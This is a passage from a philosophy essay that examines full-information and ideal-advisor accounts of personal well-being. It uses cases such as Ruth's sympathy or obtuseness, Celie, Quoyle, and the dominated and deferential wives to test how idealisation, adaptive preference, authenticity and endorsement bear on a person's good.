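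Alternatively, Ruth+ could forget each life before beginning the next, and recover all the memories at the end. crazy88 and the co-author report that Sobel considers this the most plausible way for an idealised person to get the necessary experience. It lets Ruth+ live each life much as Ruth would. But when the memories return, Ruth+ must have a particular sensibility. A sympathetic Ruth+ will wince at evenings she enjoyed when she was obtuse, while an obtuse Ruth+ will remember hours of worrying about her friends and find them pointless. Either way, remembering one of the lives will be very unlike living it, and Sobel concludes that she may be unable to evaluate it properly.

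Sobel adds that the process might drive the idealised person insane, or that she might end up thinking her actual self better off dead. gwern dismisses both suggestions as obvious anthropomorphisms, since a theorist can stipulate a sturdier mind. But crazy88 and the co-author reply that perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to set the standard for her good would go insane. A mind that could absorb a thousand lives without harm may be so unlike Ruth's that we have no reason to consult it about her. This reply has some force even if insanity is far-fetched, because each thing we add to Ruth+ to help her survive the process makes her less like Ruth.

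Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limits removed by idealisation "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy compares this with Michael Sandel's complaint that the imaginary people who choose Rawls's principles of justice are too detached from the particular contexts that make decisions possible. Ruth's obtuseness is a limit of this kind. It is largely a failure to notice things, so full information would remove it, but it is also what would make the obtuse life comfortable.

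### Could one person appreciate both lives?

A defender might ignore how Ruth+ acquires her knowledge and stipulate that she has it all at once. Rosati begins with the common thought that people could evaluate their options if they had enough information about them at once. She argues that for some options nobody could be in that position.

Norlin explains her argument by comparing Ruth's kind of choice with a choice between liquorice and peach ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes, or leave her with different tastes than eating peach would have. But choosing between sympathy and obtuseness means choosing whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or stifle them. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be as changeable as a chameleon. Rosati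 thinks such an advisor would have no independent personality, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other.

Norlin objects that Rosati has not shown such an advisor to be impossible. He says she can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Novelists give his objection some support. A good novelist can write convincingly from the point of view of a considerate woman in one chapter and an oblivious man in the next, and still have opinions about which of them has the better life. But these opinions come from the novelist's own character. The example suggests that one person can understand two incompatible lives quite well, but that she needs a settled character of her own to choose between them.

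The obvious character to give Ruth+ is Ruth's. Ruth+ would understand both lives and then choose between them by what Ruth already cares about. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, all desire-based accounts of well-being rest on the intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own, and this approach fits that intuition. It works well if Ruth has some relevant concern, such as a wish to be a good friend. But if she is already obtuse, Ruth+ will judge sympathy by standards that Ruth acquired through her obtuseness, which is the kind of accident an ideal-advisor account was supposed to correct for. If the theorist lets a full appreciation of sympathy change those standards, Ruth+ no longer has Ruth's character.

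### The same facts in different forms

Facts can cause a similar problem without any new experience, because A+ must represent them in some form. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy requires a person to represent the science of his day to himself vividly and repeatedly. Velleman objects that the same fact can affect a person's desires differently depending on how he represents it. Loeb (1995) also raises the manner of presentation as an objection to Brandt in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*.

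Suppose an obtuse Ruth would spend two evenings out of three alone for forty years. This comes to nearly ten thousand evenings, which sounds much lonelier. A film of one such evening would affect her differently again, and the effect would depend on which evening it showed.

Railton could reply that Ruth+ reasons perfectly, so she can see that the two figures are equivalent and will not let the choice between them influence her. This seems right about the figures but less convincing about the film and a written record of the same evening, because a face on a screen can move someone in a way that a sentence does not, even if she knows that both record the same event. A full-information account needs effects of this kind, since only a more vivid representation of the sickness could have changed what Sidgwick's champagne drinker wanted.

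So the theorist needs a standard for what A+ should imagine and how vividly. A man who spends an hour picturing nothing but vomiting will probably refuse a glass that would have done him no harm. One sensible standard is that imagining an experience should move A+ about as much as the experience would move A. This is enough to settle the champagne case. To apply it to the evenings Ruth spends alone, we also need to know whether she is sympathetic or obtuse, because an evening that would distress a sympathetic Ruth might suit an obtuse one very well.

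Loeb also objects to limiting the facts to the science of the person's own day. According to gwern's outline, Loeb thinks this would make a person's good implausibly relative. What is good for someone could change when a laboratory published its results, even if nothing in that person's life had changed. Railton avoids this by requiring full information, but then A+ has far more to learn. Loeb observes that learning enough might take lifetimes, and that one's judgement may keep changing as one learns more.

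### Experiences that change the person

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) helps explain why Ruth's choice is so much harder to idealise than a choice about pineapple. Paul calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and *personally* transformative if it changes her central preferences or her sense of who she is. Someone who tastes durian, a tropical fruit, for the first time learns what it tastes like but otherwise stays much the same. Having a first child is often transformative in both ways. Paul mainly asks how anyone can rationally choose such an experience when she does not know what it will be like and will judge it afterwards by different preferences.

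The two kinds of transformation are still a problem for A+, even though he is not choosing in ignorance. Suppose that a man can learn what it is like to love his own child only by having one. A+ then needs to have had that experience, or something indistinguishable from it. But part of the experience is coming to love the child, and someone who loves a child no longer judges parenthood as an undecided man does, so the theorist cannot add this knowledge to A without changing him in other ways.

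How often this happens is partly an empirical question. Someone who has raised younger brothers and sisters may have a fair idea of what it is like to be a parent, and people learn a lot from friends who have children. Paul's examples work best when the person has had no similar experience.

When a parent says that she would never go back, she may have discovered how good parenthood is for her, or she may only have acquired a strong preference for it. First-hand experience does not show which of these has happened. A heroin addict knows what heroin is like far better than his doctor does, but hardly anyone concludes that he is the better judge of whether it is good for him. A theorist who gives the idealised self, A+, new experience must therefore decide which effects of that experience count as learning.

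Paul suggests that people can decide whether to have a transformative experience by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. This may be reasonable advice for A, who cannot find out beforehand, but it gives no guidance to A+, who is supposed to know already.

### Does A+ need perfect knowledge?

gwern traces Sobel's argument to the premise that whoever judges the lives must not make mistakes. If we drop that premise, it no longer matters so much that Ruth+ remembers a life imperfectly. gwern also thinks that the premise proves too much. If we treated lives and judges as computer programs, a theorem in computer science, Rice's theorem, would show that no general procedure could correctly decide of every possible life whether it is good. This would count against any judge with any non-trivial ethical system, and not just against A+.

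gwern also describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell, whose idealised judge compares lives two at a time and uses a points system to deal with ties and inconsistent rankings. Campbell wants the resulting ranking to be accurate even if it is not perfectly precise. He points out that we accept rough comparisons in ordinary life, for instance between flavours of ice cream.

This is a good reply if A+ is a way of *finding out* what is good for A, because an estimate can be close to the truth as long as something else determines the truth. But as crazy88 and the co-author point out, an ideal-advisor theory is supposed to *define* what is good for a person, so it has to give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case.

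Railton cannot solve this problem by appealing to the reduction basis, because that basis contains only the facts that A+ would use in forming his wishes. If nothing settles whether Ruth+ is sympathetic or obtuse, nothing settles which facts about Ruth she would use, so there is no exact answer for a rough one to approximate.

### Comparing fewer lives

Another reply is that A+ does not have to compare every possible life. In the discussion below gwern's outline, a commenter imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who each live for one day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, while Bob is beaten up all day by angry baboons. Anyone can see that Alice has the better life. gwern replies that anyone can also see that a program containing only a halt instruction will halt, but this does not solve the general problem of determining which programs halt. The discussion then turns to what the claim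 that people cannot judge lives means. If it means only that there is at least one comparison they cannot make, they may still be able to make every comparison that actually comes up.

Murphy allows that a theory that requires less information might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept a version on which a person knows everything she is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know about her options. In her positive proposals, Rosati refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", under which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

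This settles the cases of Lonnie's drinks and of Alice and Bob. But the hard comparisons come up in common decisions, such as whether to have children, leave a religion, or retrain in middle age.

Somebody also has to decide which options are relevant. A girl's family may never have thought of university as a possibility for her. If her advisor compares only the lives she regards as open to her, the advice will leave out university. A few years of schooling might add it to her list and change what she thinks of the other lives on it. Limiting the advisor to what she is capable of knowing does not avoid the difficulty, because people become capable of knowing more through training. An obtuse Ruth, for example, cannot appreciate sympathy today but might after five years among patient friends.

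### Imagination without limits

The opposite approach is to remove every limit on A+'s imagination, as Railton's word "unqualified" seems to permit. gwern accuses Sobel and Loeb of mistaking human problems for problems that any mind would have. Against Loeb, gwern argues that the laws of human psychology describe only one of the many kinds of mind that physics allows, so a being with much greater powers is not impossible.

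gwern also reports two theses that develop this line of thought. Beaulieu argues that someone with enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints, and that we should welcome the changes in desire that come with more information. Tupa thinks that an ideal judge could assess a life flawlessly from facts about it, without taking up the viewpoint of the person who lives it. He has "a hard time seeing" how knowing what something is like could be evaluative in any important sense.

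Suppose all this is possible, and Ruth+ knows exactly how each life would feel to the Ruth who lived it, without distortion from faulty memory. She still has to prefer one of the lives. If Tupa is right, her knowledge of what they are like favours neither, so her preference must come from what she already cares about, and it matters a great deal whether she has kept Ruth's cares or acquired others. If Tupa is wrong and the knowledge does move her, how it moves her depends on her sensibilities. These can hardly still be the obtuse Ruth's, because we have turned a woman who rarely notices other people's feelings into one who can feel all of them exactly. This may change her character more than any schooling could.

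So a theorist cannot give A+ complete experience and education without also deciding how much of A's character to change. Ruth+ might remember both lives as a sympathetic woman would, remember them as Ruth would now, or know them only from descriptions. Each would make her a different advisor, and we cannot choose between them using only the instruction to inform her fully.

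## Why might full information leave a person's judgement defective?

Even if a theorist could overcome every difficulty about experience and give A+ complete knowledge, A+'s judgement of A's life might still be defective. Hawkins argues this in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* (2008), accepting for the sake of argument that one person could have full information.

She observes that many people are strikingly limited in what they can appreciate about their own lives, partly because of their surroundings and partly because of their psychology. She compares these limits to a horizon, and calls the difficulty they create for subjectivism the *horizon problem*. A subjectivist wants to build a person's good out of that person's attitudes, but some of those attitudes are plainly bad guides to it. So he has to separate the sound attitudes from the flawed ones by a standard that the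 person herself could accept, or he is no longer deferring to her point of view. Information and good reasoning seem ideal for this, because almost everyone agrees that they improve judgement.

### Celie and Quoyle

Two of the cases come from novels. Celie, in Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, grows up with a stepfather who sexually abuses her and gives away the two children she bears him. He then forces her to marry a man known only as Mr. —, who works her like a slave, beats her, and constantly tells her that she is stupid and ugly. Celie accepts this for years. She slowly changes after getting to know her stepson's wife Sophia and her husband's mistress Shug Avery, who do not put up with such treatment. Eventually she leaves, though she could have left all along.

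Celie does not enjoy her life and desperately wants the beatings to stop, but she doesn't fully grasp how much better her life could be. She already knows that some women leave violent husbands. Her idealised self, Celie+, would also know how a woman on her own gets by, how intelligent and tough Celie really is, that she is a talented seamstress, and that many people could love her. Hawkins thinks Celie+ might know all this and still feel that Celie does not matter. She might agree that a woman who left would be happier, but not see leaving as better for *Celie*, because she feels Celie is unworthy of such a life.

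Quoyle, in E. Annie Proulx's *The Shipping News*, is a big, awkward man from an unloving family. He loathes himself and has never had a relationship with a woman when he meets Petal Bear, who marries him because he is useful to her. She steals his money, insults him, and disappears for weeks with other men, while he keeps adoring her and hoping she will come to love him. She dies in a car crash as she is leaving him. Quoyle recovers only after an aunt persuades him to move to Newfoundland, where he makes friends and finds that he is good at writing a newspaper column.

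Quoyle already knows that he could divorce Petal Bear and change the lock on the door. Quoyle+ would also know that she will never love him and that things would go well in Newfoundland. This would presumably end his hope, but might not end his devotion. In the novel, Quoyle at first cannot stop mourning her, even though he fully realises she died while abandoning him and their daughters. If Quoyle+ still loathes himself, he may think an occasional visit from Petal Bear is as much as Quoyle should ask for.

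### The dominated housewife

The economist Amartya Sen wrote about people reconciled to deprivation, such as the hopeless beggar and the "dominated housewife". They may take pleasure in small mercies and suppress their suffering to survive. Sen thought it would be a deep ethical mistake to conclude that they are missing little.

Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if restricted or oppressive circumstances have shaped it so that a person wants or accepts less. In the standard example, which the social theorist Jon Elster took from a fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, so he convinces himself that they are sour.

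Full information would correct the fox's judgement, because the grapes are not sour. It might also correct the judgement of someone who has merely suppressed the knowledge of how much she suffers. Hawkins therefore develops Sen's housewife into a harder case. Food is short in the wife's community, where people think men and boys should eat as they wish while women make do with what is left. She is malnourished, usually exhausted, and often lonely and sad. Her parents brought her up to believe that a woman should submit to her husband's authority, and she has long since made this value her own.

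The wife's idealised self would know about the healthier and more pleasant lives that women lead elsewhere. But she thinks that women should be subservient, and those women are not. She can accept that their lives are more pleasant but still deny that such a life would be better for her. On Railton's definition, if the idealised self wants the actual wife to stay and obey, then doing so is good for the wife.

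### How a valuation survives the facts

Information can change what people value. If the wife thinks that women should obey men only because she believes that women are less intelligent, learning the truth would end her commitment to obedience. But many values do not depend on a factual belief in this way, and hers may not.

She might also learn that two of her values conflict. Suppose she wants to fulfil what she regards as a woman's proper role but also wants a pleasanter life, and she learns that she cannot have both in her society. She will have to give one up, but knowing about the conflict does not settle which. If her commitment to subservience is deep enough, she may give up the pleasanter life. Perfect instrumental rationality does not help her, because it concerns the choice of means and she has to choose between ends.

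Low self-worth can also survive full information because it is partly a feeling. Celie feels worthless partly because she believes she is stupid and unlovable, but correcting these beliefs may not change the feeling. Hawkins points to highly talented people who spend years in therapy trying to recover their self-esteem, although their successes have already disproved any false beliefs about their talents. She treats this as well known and cites no studies of it. But her argument does not require it to be common, because one clear case of a fully informed advisor recommending a bad life counts against a definition of a person's good. Stipulating that A+ has no psychiatric illness would not be enough either, since many people with low self-esteem have none. In one version of Quoyle's story, his low self-esteem comes from an inborn sensitivity to rejection.

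Asking A+ for advice, as Railton does, helps with a craving like the alcoholic's, because the informed alcoholic can judge the craving by his other values. Celie's low opinion of herself is harder to deal with, because Celie+ relies on it when she decides what to want for Celie.

Most people would probably reply that Celie+ has confused what would benefit Celie with what Celie deserves. But a theorist who *defines* what benefits Celie as what Celie+ wants for her cannot say this without the circularity that Shemmer found in requiring A+ to be benevolent.

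### The deferential wife

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who defers to her husband without believing that women are inferior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009), Hill's Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, has sex when he is in the mood, and moves where he wants to live. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She believes that women are men's equals, mentally and physically, if not their superiors. But she thinks a wife's proper role is to serve her husband, and she is glad and proud to do it.

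The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such a woman may reason perfectly well. She may see that anyone with intrinsic worth would respect herself, but her upbringing has given her a mistaken idea of her own worth. If her worth is a fact like any other, perhaps A+ should know it. But this would add a moral truth to the facts about psychology, history and circumstances that Railton gives A+. The theorist would then have to decide which moral claims are true before finding out what is good for anyone.

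Hill objects that the Deferential Wife is servile, because he thinks she is confused about her rights and fails to recognise her moral status. He may be right, but it does not follow that her life is going badly *for her*, and unlike Sen's housewife she seems happy with it. Her case is therefore good evidence that someone can keep a valuation after learning the facts, but weaker evidence that advice based on that valuation would be wrong.

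### More vivid information

A defender of full information could say that the critics underestimate what it includes. Hawkins supposes that the dominated wife "knows about" other lives, whereas A+ has vivid knowledge and unlimited powers of imagination. The wife's idealised self would imagine exactly what it is like to go to bed well fed in a house where nobody gives her orders, and would imagine her own hungry evenings just as clearly. Perhaps nobody who had imagined both could still advise the wife to go hungry.

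That is possible, but it depends on how she imagines the other life. If she imagines leaving with her present values, she may correctly foresee being ashamed of herself. If she imagines leaving and her values changing, she will foresee being contented, but she may view that contentment as a devout believer views the contentment of someone who has lost their faith. Vividness is even less likely to help Quoyle, because he lives with Petal Bear's contempt and it is hard to see how he could have a more vivid impression of it.

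A+ would also know how A came to have her values, which can make a big difference. Hawkins gives an example from Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, about Hindu widows in the 1930s, whom custom often condemned to poverty and isolation in special homes. A young man tells Shakuntala, an older resident, that people invented the rules for widows to spare families the expense of feeding and caring for these women, and that the rules do not reflect any deep religious insight. Shakuntala is shocked at first, but by the end of the film she asks him to help a seven-year-old widow escape.

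Some dominated wives might react as Shakuntala did, but how a person reacts to the history of her values depends on what else she values. A wife's parents might have loved her, sent her to a school that taught subservience every day, and forbidden her to talk to a neighbouring group with other views. People who already believe in open inquiry will find this sinister, but a wife who lacks that belief and trusts her parents completely could learn every detail of her education and be grateful for it. This is also a problem for the authenticity tests of L. W. Sumner and John Christman, which are meant to determine whether a person's values are really her own.

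### Making the best of a bad situation

Other defenders deny that these people are judging badly. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that most supposed victims of adaptive preference are rational people with poor options or too little information. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all relevant information. Someone can have such a preference without feeling any craving or frustration. Villagers who have never complained about dirty water may still prefer clean water, because they would choose it if they could get it.

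Baber applies this to women in India whose lives the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has described. Jayamma hauled bricks at a kiln for starvation wages and did not complain. Nussbaum thought that Jayamma lacked a sense of herself as a person with rights. Baber thinks it more likely that Jayamma saw how things went for other women like her, concluded that she could not get a better job, and decided not to waste energy being upset.

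Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, because she thought she would otherwise be homeless. When she found that her own family would take her in, contrary to custom, she chose to live with them. On Baber's reading, she had always preferred a home without beatings to one with them, and a home with occasional beatings to no home.

An informed advisor would have no difficulty advising Vasanti. Her idealised self would know that her family would take her back, so it would want her to go. The same may be true of Celie, to the extent that she stayed because she didn't know how to escape.

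It is much less plausible for Quoyle. Baber judges whether people's preferences have really changed partly by what they do when something better comes within reach. Vasanti took the better option, and the fox in the fable jumps for the grapes when he finds that he can get them. Baber contrasts Vasanti and the fox with the bank employees held hostage in Stockholm in 1973, who became attached to the robbers. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, begged Sweden's prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Quoyle could always have changed the lock but did not want to, so he has more in common with the hostages than with Vasanti.

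Baber also argues that more information can change opinions that look like deeply held values. In one global survey, 96 percent of Rwandan women said a husband can be justified in beating his wife. But such attitudes can change quickly. In Nigeria, the share of women who thought wife-beating was all right fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39 to 10 percent over a similar period. Rani, Bonu and Diop-Sidibé found that secondary or higher education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating. Paid work was not a consistent predictor, and in many countries women who worked for pay were at least as likely as other women to accept wife-beating.

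Baber argues that many of the women were reporting the local rules, not endorsing them. People who have never heard of other rules may not distinguish what is permitted where they live from what is right. Education and wealth make them aware that people live differently elsewhere.

This may well explain some of the figures, but the figures do not show that information alone changed anyone's mind. A girl who goes to secondary school learns that other societies have other rules, but she also makes new friends, and her teachers may treat her as someone whose opinions matter. Baber allows that some women might know all the relevant facts, including facts about other moral codes, and still prefer to live under a code that subordinates them. She thinks genuine adaptive preferences are uncommon. That may be enough for her purposes, since her main concern is how to help poor women, but it does not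 deal with the uncommon cases.

Some people are also right to want less than they once did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Donald Bruckner's example of Veronica, a talented tennis player who hopes to compete in the Olympics. After years of practice, she realises she will not be good enough and comes to prefer being a local star. Her preference has adapted to her opportunities, perhaps without her noticing, and she is probably better off for it.

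In other cases, an outsider may not understand the choice. Uma Narayan discusses Sufi Pirzada women who wear the burqa. They know it is uncomfortable and makes accidents more likely, but they weigh this against their reputation and the economic and political consequences of going without it. She compares them to Western women who don't want to be seen without makeup. A theorist therefore cannot assume that a judgement is defective just because circumstances shaped it, or because he would have chosen differently.

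### Whose values?

The dominated wife may still seem to be someone we simply disagree with about obedience. If she is fully informed and still thinks her life is better than the alternatives, perhaps calling her mistaken only expresses our own dislike of subservience, which should not sway a subjectivist.

Serene Khader avoids the charge of smuggling in values by stating them openly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we believe the person might give up under better conditions. People from different cultures would work out together what basic flourishing includes, presumably including adequate nutrition. The definition then clearly applies to the malnourished wife, but it relies on an objective standard of what is good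 for people.

Hawkins thinks we can criticise the wife's judgement without such a standard, because the wife would appreciate the healthier, pleasanter life if she were living it and held the values that go with it. On this view, the life would be good for her from the point of view she would then have, although she cannot recognise this from her present one. An objectivist, by contrast, may hold that freedom would make her life better even if she could never appreciate it.

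This is a good answer to the charge that the verdict has nothing to do with the wife's own attitudes, but by itself it doesn't favour leaving over staying. Suppose different parents could have brought up an independent woman to be proud of serving a husband. She too would have appreciated that life from within, as Hill's Deferential Wife seems to appreciate hers, but we would not conclude that she ought to have lived it.

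Suffering seems to make the difference. Hawkins says our intuition about the dominated wife comes partly from the fact that her values make her unable to appreciate how bad acute suffering is. Hunger and exhaustion feel bad to her whatever she thinks about obedience. Hill's wife is not suffering in this way, so there is much less reason to think she is mistaken about her own good.

Railton cannot easily use this answer. The wife's idealised self would know that she could come to love the other life, just as Lonnie+ knows which new tastes Lonnie could acquire. But this counts in favour of leaving only if she gives it some weight. She may instead take it as a warning that women who leave get used to living wrongly. Hawkins concludes that subjectivists should reconsider how much authority they give to a person's current outlook.

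### Transforming experiences

In both novels, the main characters change mostly because of other people. Celie watches Sophia stand up to her husband, and Shug later becomes attached to Celie. Quoyle gains friends and an aunt who is kind to him. Both characters also learn new facts, so the stories cannot show that information alone would have failed. But being treated as worth caring about probably did a lot for them that a list of their talents would not have done.

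In *Impossible Dreams*, Babbitt (1996) makes experiences of this kind central to her account of rationality. She argues that in systematically unjust societies, self-respect and human dignity may be impossible dreams for some people. To be rational, they may have to transform their deepest aims and values instead of realising them. She had already defended the role of transformation experiences in rational deliberation in her 1993 essay, *Feminism and Objective Interests*. Hawkins credits her as one of the few critics to identify the problem as evaluative.

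Babbitt criticises the liberal view that a choice is autonomous if the person makes it with full information, good reasoning and a vivid awareness of the likely consequences. These are nearly the same improvements that turn A into A+. She credits this view with respecting individuals without implying that whatever they choose is good for them. But she argues that oppression can leave someone without a sense of self that would support a full sense of flourishing. Better information and reasoning will not give them one, and may only help them pursue their existing aims more efficiently. On Babbitt's account, the person has to change before they can see what is in their interest.

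A already changes in something like this way in Railton's account of how people learn from experience, as with the student whose preferences changed when he took philosophy courses. Babbitt's argument suggests that A+ may need to change in this way too. A theorist who agreed could let Celie+ have years of friendship with a woman like Shug before asking what she wants for Celie, and Celie+ would then probably want Celie to leave.

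But the Stockholm hostages also had a transforming experience. Ehnmark later said that "all your values, the morals you have, change in some way". If we gave Celie+ several more years with Mr. — instead of a friendship with Shug, she might become even surer that Celie should stay. Most people would say that the friendship improves her judgement and the extra years of abuse make it worse. The theorist has to explain why, and he cannot answer that the friendship leads her to want what is good for Celie.

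## Which changes would make the idealised self more autonomous?

Friendship with Shug seems to leave Celie better able to think for herself, while more years with Mr. — would probably leave her less able. A theorist could therefore prefer the friendship because it would make Celie+ more autonomous, without appealing to what is good for Celie. He could permit only the changes that enrich A+'s autonomy, but he would have to say which changes those are.

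People use the word "autonomy" for several things. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, distinguishes self-governance, the authenticity of a person's attitudes, independence from other people, and ideas about freedom and responsibility. A change can increase one of these and reduce another. For example, if the dominated wife's brother took her from her community by force, her husband would no longer rule her, but she would be living against her own values.

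Veltman and Piper (2014) report in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* that some accounts of autonomy centre on critical self-reflection, and others on abilities, values or attitudes to oneself. Still others require control over one's circumstances and a decent range of options. Control and options matter to A's life, but they do little to improve A+ as a judge, because Railton's A+ has to advise A in A's actual circumstances. The other accounts suggest changes to A+'s mind.

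Here are five rules about which changes are permitted, each with the advice A+ would most plausibly give under it. Every rule permits the improvements that the facts-only rule permits.

| Rule | Permitted changes | Advice to the dominated wife | Advice to Quoyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | Gain full information, vivid imagination and faultless reasoning about means | Probably stay | May be to settle for Petal Bear's visits |
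| History | Lose values that A would have resisted acquiring | Stay, if she trusted her teachers | Depends on how he lost his self-esteem |
| Endorsement | Lose desires that A's attitudes to his own desires reject | Stay | Depends on whether he wishes he thought better of himself |
| Abilities | Gain trained imagination, critical reflection and responsiveness to reasons | Leave, if she has good reason to | Probably change the lock |
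| Self-worth | Gain attitudes such as self-worth and self-trust | Unclear, since she may already respect herself | Change the lock |

### Facts and reasoning

Railton's A+ follows the facts-only rule, whose neutral standard is truth. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* points out that we can call a belief correct if it is true, without assuming anything about well-being. There is no such standard for correct character traits. For example, a philosopher might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, or a business degree if he became more worldly.

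Yet what people come to want depends on their traits as well as on what they know. Someone may be too shy to see the appeal of singing in public, or too impatient to see the appeal of being a parent, and she might overcome either trait. According to the essay, Rosati showed that the considerations that lead theorists to give the idealised self more information also push them to give it more education and different traits of character. Shyness or a lack of training, like ignorance, can keep someone from wanting what would enrich her life.

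New facts can make a person more autonomous, as they did for Shakuntala. But the wife's idealised self may still value obedience, and Quoyle's idealised self may still loathe himself.

### Values that a person would have resisted

L. W. Sumner wanted a way to filter out values like the dominated wife's. As Hawkins explains, Sumner holds that well-being is *authentic happiness*. By happiness he means a stable, positive attitude to the conditions of one's life, which includes both judging that one's life meets one's standards and feeling fulfilled. But oppressed people may lower their standards until a bad life meets them, so Sumner adds two conditions. The person's assessment of her life must be informed, meaning that further information would not change it. She must also hold the values behind it autonomously, meaning that they are truly her own.

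Sumner does not commit himself to a full definition of authenticity. He hopes to combine the best parts of several theories, and thinks the most promising is John Christman's, which judges a value by how the person came to hold it. Everyone gets values from other people, so Christman has to separate acceptable ways of acquiring them from unacceptable ones. In 1991 he proposed a test, which works as follows for a person A who holds a value X:

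1. Look at how A came to hold X, and ask whether the conditions at the time made it impossible for A to reflect on what was happening.
2. If A could reflect, ask whether A would have resisted coming to hold X had A paid attention to the process.
3. If A could not reflect, ask whether A would have resisted had those conditions been absent and had A paid attention.
4. Count X as authentically A's own only if A would not have resisted.

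Suppose a boarding school lets its pupils sleep only four hours a night and makes them chant the founder's maxims until they believe them. An exhausted boy cannot reflect on what the chanting is doing to him, so we ask whether he would have resisted if he had been rested and had noticed its effect. If so, his belief in the maxims is not authentic.

Christman later revised the test. He now asks how the person regards the value in light of its origin, because someone can think he acquired a good value by bad means. A man may hate the way his father beat honesty into him and still be glad he is honest. Christman also now asks whether the person would feel alienated from the value, rather than whether the person would reject it.

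The test suits Sumner because it excludes no value for its content, so a nun can authentically value obedience. It also relies on the person's own reaction to her upbringing, so a theorist who discards one of her values can claim to be following her judgement. An ideal-advisor theorist could also use the test, by giving A full information and then removing the influence of any value that fails it.

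Hawkins applies this test to the dominated wife, looking back at her loving parents and the school that taught her subservience. The school severely punished girls who showed signs of independent thought, and Sumner and Christman would both regard such conditions as oppressive. But the test depends on whether she herself would have resisted them.

We have to imagine the child before she came to believe that women are inferior, because otherwise the value we are testing would influence the result. Even then, she has an outlook, which includes trust in her teachers but no particular attachment to open inquiry. Christman seems to assume that she would resist bad values because nothing in her would yet stop her from doing so. Hawkins replies that she also lacks anything that would support resistance.

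So the girl's subservience may pass the test. Giving her full information as an adult does not help, because she will judge the information by her subservient values. Christman could accept this and call her subservience authentic if she would not feel alienated from it, even knowing how she acquired it. But that would not help Sumner, who needs the condition to exclude people's bad judgements about their own lives.

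A theorist might instead ask how the girl would have reacted if she had been a capable critical thinker. Many girls would then resist. But the theorist would be judging her upbringing by abilities and values she did not have, and would need a reason for adding them. The question is even more awkward to ask about very young children. It is hard to say whether a three-year-old would have resisted learning to feel ashamed if she had reflected on it, because a three-year-old who could do so would be a very unusual child.

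Hawkins then retells Quoyle's story without the oppression. Nobody abuses him, but he has a trait that psychiatrists call rejection-sensitivity. People with this trait feel worse than most when someone is rude to them, gets angry with them or ignores them. Hawkins takes it to be inborn, fairly common, and only a minor variant of normal psychology.

Quoyle's parents favour good-looking, assertive people, and he is awkward and shy. Their disapproval hurts him so much that he tries hard to meet their standards, and in doing so he adopts them himself. He cannot meet them, and his repeated failures eventually leave him with so little self-esteem that he is an easy target for Petal Bear. By then, it does not help him to learn that some people care for men who are neither handsome nor assertive.

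This process doesn't seem abnormal or morally suspect. A brother without the trait could have grown up in the same house with his self-esteem intact. Quoyle's low opinion of himself comes partly from his own nature, so Hawkins thinks we should hesitate to call it inauthentic. The psychological details need not be exactly right, as long as some human traits work roughly this way.

Quoyle might well have resisted as a boy if he had understood what was happening to him and foreseen decades of self-loathing. But this makes the test depend on where the process leads, when Christman wanted to judge how the value formed. A medical student who foresaw how guilty she would feel about patients she could not save might resist acquiring a doctor's conscience, but hardly anyone would conclude that her conscience was not her own.

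Hawkins retells the wife's story in the same way, this time with parents who use no special school or harsh punishments. They value female subservience, and their daughter comes to value it because she trusts them. People's own values can make them poor judges of their lives. One could widen the definition of an oppressive upbringing to cover this case, but Hawkins thinks that would be unhelpful.

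### Desires that a person endorses

A theorist could ignore where a desire came from and consider what the person thinks of it now. A *higher-order* attitude is an attitude to one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish that he did not want to smoke. Under the endorsement rule, A+ keeps the desires that the person endorses through such attitudes and loses the ones the person rejects.

The best-known source of this idea is a 1971 essay by Harry Frankfurt that compares two drug addicts. Both want the drug, but the willing addict is content to want it and the unwilling addict wishes he did not. As Knutzen explains, each addict's desire is his own in one sense, but in another sense it is more truly his own if he identifies with it. Frankfurt later used the term "outlaw" for a desire that a person does not identify with.

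An A+ idealised in this way would have no unwelcome cravings. But the dominated wife approves of her obedience and would presumably be ashamed to lose it, so her idealised self would still want her to stay. If Quoyle wishes he thought better of himself, as many people who seek therapy do, Quoyle+ will lose the self-loathing and will probably want him to change the lock. If he thinks his low opinion of himself is accurate, Quoyle+ will keep it. The endorsement rule therefore does more for people who are already divided about themselves than for those whose circumstances have shaped them most thoroughly.

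The higher-order attitude may also be the one that needs correcting. Suppose a man has built his whole life around music but wishes he cared about it less, because his father despised musicians. On the endorsement rule, A+ would lose the love of music. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* supports letting A+ keep it. On its theory, a person has *core* convictions, values and projects on which most of his other attitudes depend. Higher-order desires typically reflect this core, but when the two conflict, the core makes him who he is. A theorist may correct peripheral beliefs and desires, such as whims and particular wants, but should leave the core largely intact.

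This gives a better result for the musician. But it does not change the advice to the wife or Quoyle, because she has presumably built her life around subservience, and he may have built his around the thought that he deserves little.

### Value-neutral and value-laden theories

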